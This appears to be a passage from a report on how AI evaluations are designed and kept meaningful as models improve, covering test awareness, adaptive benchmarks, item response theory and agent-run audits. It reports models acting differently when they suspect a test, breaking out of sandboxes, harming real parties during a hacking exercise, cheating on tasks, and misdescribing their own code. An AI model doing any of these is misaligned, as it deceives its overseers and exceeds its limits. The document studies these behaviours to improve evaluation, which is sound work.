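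Describing a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one small model, although most models changed much less. In a separate experiment, a small DeepSeek model firmly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals, and compliance hardly rose. A model's ability to detect tests was also a poor predictor of most of the other things Nayan and colleagues measured. Only one of the 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was significant.

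The most informative study of more capable models, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), directly compares tests with real use. It examined how AI agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision *less* often in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Some gaps were substantial, and the largest were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

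Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate. So a model that wrongly thinks it is being tested for persistence, for example, may push past a restriction that it would respect in real use. If that is common, some safety tests overstate how often models fail. The result depends on how closely the real situations matched the tests, and a close match is hard to arrange because real users rarely create the dilemmas that testers do.

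*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that found an effect in the more worrying direction. On a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

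This may be compatible with the OpenAI result, because the line told Fable 5.2 that somebody was measuring its *behaviour*, which comes close to stating the objective. Both results would follow if models respond to what they think a grader wants but respond little to simply knowing they are in a test. In that case, how often a model mentions a test would be a poor measure of how far its behaviour differs between testing and use.

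### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

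A few months earlier, Mythos 5 had caused real harm during a hacking exercise that AISI ran on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the model's safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Later models behaved better when researchers investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or awareness of being evaluated.

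The drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test raises the same question. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training changed only how often the model suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 would still use outside credentials or files in 39% of the scenarios where it didn't suspect one, and in none where it did. To score 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios.

AISI's figure of 96% shows that this is possible, but a different measure makes it look less likely. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. If suspicion had prevented the behaviour in only 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the model would have scored about 22%. However, neither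 the 96% nor the 43% comes from the sandbox test, and a model may be more suspicious in some settings than in others.

Opus 5.5 provides better evidence that training helped. It scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox but voiced less suspicion, and awareness shaped a choice in 36% of its audit transcripts. If suspicion were the main cause of the low scores, Opus 5.5 should probably have done worse than Mythos 5.2. This argument is weaker if Opus 5.5 often recognised the sandbox without saying so.

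The 39% for Mythos 5 may be misleading too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it made the same assumption in the sandbox, it may have behaved worse there than it would in ordinary work, and part of the apparent improvement would be due to an inflated starting figure. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its claims about simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

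Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed on misalignment. Cheema complains that Anthropic measured how common evaluation awareness was but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An experiment could estimate this by running the same sandbox scenarios while raising the model's suspicion in some runs and lowering it in others. If training explains the improvement, the rate should stay near 3% throughout. If suspicion explains it, the rate should climb towards 39% as suspicion falls. Fifty scenarios would be enough to tell these extremes apart, since we would expect about two incidents in the first case and about 20 in the second. A smaller effect would take many more scenarios to detect, with about 750 needed in each condition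 for an 80% chance of distinguishing 3% from 6%.

Researchers can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested by making the scenarios more realistic, or by suppressing the internal activity that represents a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or strengthening this activity changed safety-related behaviour. Such interventions can also disturb other abilities, so researchers need to check that random changes of similar size don't have the same effect. Comparing runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't would be easier but less reliable, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave.

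The most direct check, which Hsu and Arnesen used, is to compare the test with similar decisions in real use. But for behaviour as rare and serious as leaving a sandbox, there may be too few real cases to give a useful estimate.

### Passing by finding the answer

A model can also pass a test by looking up the answer while it works. This differs from contamination, where the answer was in the training data. Some SWE-Bench Pro set-ups, for example, left a project's later history in place, where the model could find the answer. A private copy of the old training data would not reveal this, and neither would a better grader of the final patch, because the patch is correct. To detect it, testers have to read the record of what the model did.

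Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks and never looks for answers, while model B solves 60% on its own and finds the published fix for half of the rest. B scores 80% and appears to be the better programmer. In every 100 tasks, there are 40 that B could not have solved alone, and the test detects only 20 of them.

A developer with a broken program may be delighted if the model finds an existing fix. Looking one up is cheating when the instructions forbid it or when the model presents the fix as its own work. Even when it isn't cheating, it makes the test score misleading, because most new bugs have no published fix. Testers can block access to published fixes and run the tasks again, although some of the drop in scores may then come from losing documentation that a programmer would normally use.

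Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are highly capable but are not near the bottom of this table, so greater ability does not inevitably lead to more cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also describes the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The two Gemini models are almost 55 points apart despite coming from the same developer. Training probably accounts for much of the variation, as it seems to for guessing.

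On peralice's benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat, Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10%, and close to zero on most tasks, compared with an average of about 30% for Opus 5.5. These low rates are open to the same doubt as the sandbox score, because a model that recognises a cheating test may behave better in it. When peralice tried an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. In some of the other runs, the grader reported cheating, and peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. But the numbers in the code were different from the ones the model had described.

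## How can an evaluation adapt as models improve?

A fixed test loses power when models outgrow, memorise or recognise its tasks. In *adaptive evaluation*, evaluators choose, replace or generate tasks based on what models can already do. They have swapped old questions for new ones, asked people to write questions that defeat a current model, matched questions to each model's ability, and used AI agents to look for failures.

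### Replacing questions on a schedule

*LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark of about 1,000 questions for language models and a plan to replace a sixth of them each month, so that the whole set would turn over in about six months. It reports that the second update replaced 132 questions, including all those from maths olympiads. The benchmark also uses recent research papers, news articles and data sets, and a program can check every answer. The benchmark has since grown, and *Position* (2026), an analysis of claims to the state of the art, compared 58 models on 21 sets of its tasks.

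Replacing questions only partly protects LiveBench against contamination. If the makers always replace the oldest sixth each month, the questions are up to five months old just after an update, so a model whose training data ended three months ago could have seen about half of them. The makers also acknowledge that having to keep finding and checking new questions is a drawback, and if the updates stop, LiveBench becomes an ordinary fixed benchmark.

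New questions don't necessarily distinguish between good models. LiveBench's questions are updated, but its top models were almost tied when Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation. New questions written in the same way as the old ones also miss the same failures.

### Writing questions that defeat a current model

Dynabench, a platform that AI researchers at Facebook and several universities described in 2021, collected questions that a particular model got wrong. A person wrote a question, the model answered it immediately, and the person kept trying until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked that the writer's answer was right. With enough of these questions, researchers could train a better model and repeat the process against it. Humanity's Last Exam later used a similar filter, rejecting questions that leading models could already answer.

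Questions that people write to make a particular model fail reflect that model's weaknesses. Suppose model A fails 10% of all the questions people might write and model B fails 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On questions chosen because A got them wrong, A scores zero and B scores 80%, although B is the worse model. Writing questions against several models at once compares them more fairly, but it selects for the mistakes they share, and a later model that makes different mistakes may score well.

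The filter also lets through questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 2% of the questions people write have this flaw, and the model is marked wrong on all of them and on 5% of the sound ones. Flawed questions then make up 29% of those that pass the filter. Once the model fails only 1% of the sound questions, the flawed share rises to 67%, and writers need about 100 attempts to produce each sound question that the model fails, up from about 20. So as models improve, the method takes more work and checking the questions matters more.

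### Matching questions to the model

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance. The question's information about θ is

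I = a²P(1 − P),

and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions asked. The table assumes that a = 1.

| Question compared with the model | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units too hard | 2% | 0.018 | about 1,400 |
| Matched | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
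| Two units too easy | 88% | 0.105 | about 240 |
| Four units too easy | 98% | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

When discrimination (a) is 1, a question matched to the model's ability provides about as much information as fourteen questions that are four units too easy. Higher discrimination helps only near the right difficulty. Raising a from 1 to 2 increases the information in a matched question from 0.25 to 1, but reduces it from 0.018 to about 0.001 for a question four units too easy.

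Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated a and b for the questions in six benchmarks from the published results of 102 models. To test a new model, their program asks the question that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until it has asked a set number of questions. They tried this on snapshots of six models taken during training.

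Hofmann and colleagues checked whether the scores were meaningful outside the benchmark by using them to predict how models would rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 100 questions, the predictions were off by an average of 16.9 places when the researchers drew questions at random and counted correct answers, and by 8.7 places with the adaptive method. Most of the gain came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, which reduced the error to 10.6 places even with random questions. Choosing the questions did more for stability, cutting the fluctuation between successive snapshots to about a third. With 500 questions, the adaptive method predicted ranks only 0.8 places better than random questions and ordinary scoring, so it is most useful when testing is expensive.

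The method also avoided mislabelled questions. Sets of 100 questions chosen adaptively from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets. Better models usually aren't more likely to give the wrong answer listed in a faulty key, so these questions have low discrimination. This protection might fail on a contaminated benchmark, because if the stronger models have memorised more of the answers, a mislabelled question could look difficult and highly discriminating.

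On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy stopped improving over the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. The method can therefore delay saturation, but it can only choose among existing questions. It gives effectively the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models answered correctly, so a much stronger model soon reaches questions that the method can't rank. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models.

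Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, extended the method to six safety benchmarks. They counted it as successful if its ranking of ten held-out models correlated above 0.9 with the full benchmark's ranking. Wherever the method could reach that standard, it cut the number of questions by at least 80%. On AIR-Bench 2024, it cut the number by 99.9%, from 5,694 to about six.

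These are large savings, but a short test that reproduces a benchmark's ranking also misses whatever the benchmark misses. Some of the calibration also relied on few models. SafetyBench had results for 29, and holding out ten left 19 for estimating two parameters for each of up to 11,435 questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several newer projects. They include ATLAS, another adaptive test with substantial savings, and a set of simulations that examine calibration with few models and many questions.

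Spagliardi and colleagues also report that the method distinguishes between models whose safety scores are nearly perfect. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But the raw scores already showed much of that difference, since 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers and 99.9% means one. The highest estimates must also be imprecise, because prompts that a model almost always handles safely provide little information about its ability.

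A method designed to rank models can overlook failures. To build a fixed short test, Spagliardi and colleagues discard prompts on which the models hardly differed, because those prompts don't help rank them. A developer would want to know if a new model failed a prompt that every earlier model had handled safely, but the short test would not include that prompt.

### Redesigning the test

When no existing question is hard enough, evaluators have to invent a new kind. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive environments. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

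In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported in his article on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), he reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

The redesign gave models room to improve again, but on the adapted set-up that room lasted less than a year. At launch, the redesigned evaluation could hardly separate the leading models, because a task with a 1% success rate carries as little information as one with a 99% success rate. By November it could do so on the standard set-up, where the two models were nearly nine points apart. But changing the set-up moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, so comparing models tested on different set-ups would mean very little.

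The previous version lasted longer. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, but if tests take longer to build than models take to master them, their makers need to start on the next one before releasing the current one.

### Sending AI agents to look for failures

AI agents can write and run tests much faster than people can. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to explore how a model behaves. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to investigate. A model called the auditor invents the details and talks to the model under test, simulating the user and any software tools. The auditor adapts to the model's answers and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts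 for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and selects the most worrying ones for people to read.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some scenarios, the model worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed test of whether models report serious crimes could have missed this.

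Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tried to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47% in Claude models. But several models also took less action on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunity to act, which was harder to notice in the more realistic scenarios. Making a test more realistic can therefore make it less sensitive to the behaviour it was built to provoke.

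Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and added an option to test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. The current version has over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and a full audit typically takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Petri is still debug testing, because researchers choose the situations. Its scores don't estimate how often users will encounter a behaviour, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke it, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

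*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures a single behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. An agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios to provoke it, and simulates the user and tools. A judge model then scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts scoring at least 7. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version that uses Petri's auditor.

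To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show one of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or attributing moral worth to objects. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from ordinary ones. In the other case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers used the same description to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for. The result is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour somebody has described, but not that it would detect one nobody had thought of.

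They also compared the judge's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, though with so few transcripts the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, according to Anthropic's announcement. Part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions, which the researchers had refined by studying Claude models' mistakes.

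The choice of auditor also affected the results. One planted habit was to become increasingly excitable during a conversation. With other auditors, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about six points, but with GPT-5 it was only one. A team that used GPT-5 alone might have concluded that the habit was hardly there.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is correct, because the judge may not be able to tell.

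### What coding agents find and miss

With software, researchers can compare the bugs that agents find with maintainers' fixes, which are an outside record of the bugs maintainers thought worth fixing. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. Coding agents then searched the old versions without access to the internet or the projects' later history.

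Agents that had to check a whole project in one session found fewer than 1% of these bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and ran an agent on each, which raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold. The table shows four of their 14 main configurations.

| Model and reasoning effort | Maintainers' bugs found | Findings that matched a maintainer's fix | Total findings | Cost |
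|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |

The best agent missed almost 80% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and more than 90% of each agent's findings matched no fix. Most of these unmatched findings still seem to be real bugs. A panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings on which it reached a verdict. The share of false findings ranged from about 5% for the most reliable models to 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.

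The panel probably confirmed somewhat too many findings. One of the researchers checked 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. Leaving out the unsure cases, the researcher confirmed 75%, while the panel's figure for the same 180 findings was 86%. The panel confirmed nine of the findings the researcher rejected, and rejected none of those the researcher confirmed.

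Some real bugs had no match because maintainers hadn't fixed them yet. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect search for the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years would match the 18-month record only 26% to 47% of the time. The agents' match rate was much lower because they found different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle one supported type of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or that somebody has to notice on a screen. The agents mostly read code, while maintainers also hear from users.

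This resembles the "debugger's nightmare" that Frankl and colleagues described, in which fixing many real faults hardly improves reliability. The comparison is not exact, because maintainers may leave an important bug unfixed if they don't know about it or don't have time. A bug that users rarely encounter could also matter to an attacker.

### How much would more searching find?

An agent doesn't find the same things every time it runs. On average, 57% of the findings in one GPT-5.6 Luna run also appeared in another run, and the figure for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was 63%. Five Luna runs produced 5,689 distinct findings, and five more raised the total to 7,472.

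Paina and colleagues model this by giving each possible finding its own probability of appearing in a run, as in the earlier model of faults, except that nobody repairs anything between runs. In the version that fits best, a core of findings appears in nearly every run, and an unlimited number of others each appear very rarely. The number of distinct findings eventually grows in proportion to r^σ, where r is the number of runs and σ is about 0.29 for Luna. Doubling the number of runs would then add about 22% more findings, and it would take about 11 times as many runs to double the findings.

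A program has a finite number of bugs, so if the number of distinct findings kept growing with more runs, almost all of them would eventually be false. If the program has U real bugs and the runs produce K distinct findings, with K larger than U, at least a fraction 1 − U/K of the findings are false. With 10,000 real bugs and 40,000 findings, at least 75% would be false. This prediction is uncertain because it extends a pattern from five or ten runs to arbitrarily many. But it is a reason not to treat a rising number of findings as a sign that the search is still working.

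Teams can filter out some noise by keeping only findings that recur across runs. Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched a maintainer's fix 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for findings from a typical single run. However, this filter also discards the rare findings that repeated runs were meant to catch.

### Do testers improve along with models?

Automated search might remain effective as models improve, because a better model can also be a better tester. OpenAI found this when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. More capable agents also found more bugs in PROBE, where extra reasoning effort more than tripled the share of the maintainers' bugs that Luna found.

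But they mostly found more bugs of the same kinds. The number of findings an agent reported accounted for most of the variation in how many of the maintainers' bugs it found (a correlation of 0.94). The share of findings that matched a fix hardly changed, and all the agents reported a similar mix of bug types. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a maintainers' bug that all nine Luna runs had found, and a 5% chance of finding one that none of them had.

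Some agreement of this kind is natural, because some bugs are easier to find than others. But maintainers found all of these bugs, so even the ones that every model missed could be found. This supports Beizer's claim about methods. A stronger agent that reads code will find more of the bugs that reading code can reveal, but finding the others may require running the software as its users do.

The same problem may be worse when one language model tests another, because models tend to share mistakes. An auditor that shares a false belief with its target has no reason to write a scenario that tests it. Using models from different developers helps, and Petri 2.0 used two auditors and three judges for this or a similar reason. Organisers can then plant faults that only they know about to measure how much the combined models still miss.

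People also have to confirm what the agents report. In PROBE, the researcher who checked findings by hand could not decide on almost a quarter of them. If each check took ten minutes, checking the 8,285 findings from GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 1,400 hours. That would cost far more than the $1,185 spent on finding them, and the maintainers would probably still ignore most of them.

### Keeping scores comparable

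Changing a test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, and the benchmark's makers then replace a sixth of the questions with harder ones. If the model answers half of the new questions correctly and still scores 80% on the rest, its score falls to 75%.

Evaluators can correct for this by keeping some questions in both versions. In item response theory, each separately fitted scale has an arbitrary zero. Evaluators can use the shared questions to measure how far apart the two zeros are. Suppose these questions have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one. If the two scales use the same unit, adding 0.8 to the new abilities makes them comparable with the old ones.

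This works only if the shared questions are still as hard as they were. If they have leaked into the newer models' training data, their average difficulty on the new scale might appear to be −0.3. The correction then becomes 1.3, and every new model looks 0.5 units better than it is. A benchmark that changes completely over time also needs a chain of such corrections, and their errors accumulate. If each monthly correction has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error after a year is about 0.35.

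Models that have taken both tests can provide the link instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this way. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as item response theory does for each question, and estimates these together with the models' abilities.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the idea. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, these scores would put the model about 3.1 units above the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and 0.9 units above that of ARC-AGI-3, so ARC-AGI-3 would be about 2.3 units harder. An evaluator could then compare an old model that took only ARC-AGI-2 with a new model that took only ARC-AGI-3. A real index needs many models that took both tests, because any one model may be unusually good at one of them.

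A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. A model that got better at mathematics and worse at medicine might keep the same score. Converting a rise in estimated ability into a failure rate for users requires a sample of what those users ask.

Another difficulty with tests generated by agents is that improving the auditor changes the test. Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full configuration with their results. In their study of self-preference, the ranking of four Claude models was fairly stable when they changed the number of examples or the length of the conversation, but much less stable when they changed the evaluator's reasoning effort. A team that upgrades its auditor should therefore run the old and new versions on the same models at least once.

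### Retiring a test without throwing it away

A team should decide in advance when a benchmark will stop counting as evidence of progress, or it may be tempted to keep one that makes its models look good. A reasonable rule would be to stop using a benchmark for comparisons once the best models have been statistically tied near the attainable maximum in two successive rounds. If they tie well below that maximum, the team should investigate the tasks and graders before retiring the benchmark. If there is strong evidence that models have memorised the answers, the team should retire it whatever the scores are.

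A retired benchmark can still serve as a regression test. The team should freeze its tasks, grader and setup, and stop presenting the score as a measure of ability. It should also keep the questions that every model passes, including those that an adaptive test would skip, because a failure on one of them would be evidence of a regression.

Because a language model's answers vary, the team needs a rule for telling a real regression from chance. Suppose a model passes each of 500 tasks 99% of the time, so it fails five tasks in an average run. An alarm set at 12 or more failures would go off by chance about once in 200 runs. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off in about four runs out of five. For a dangerous failure, the team would need a stricter rule, such as investigating every occurrence and running the relevant tasks many times.

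Evaluators should occasionally run a retired test on an old model known to fail it. If that model now passes, the test has probably broken, as curl's fuzzing once did.
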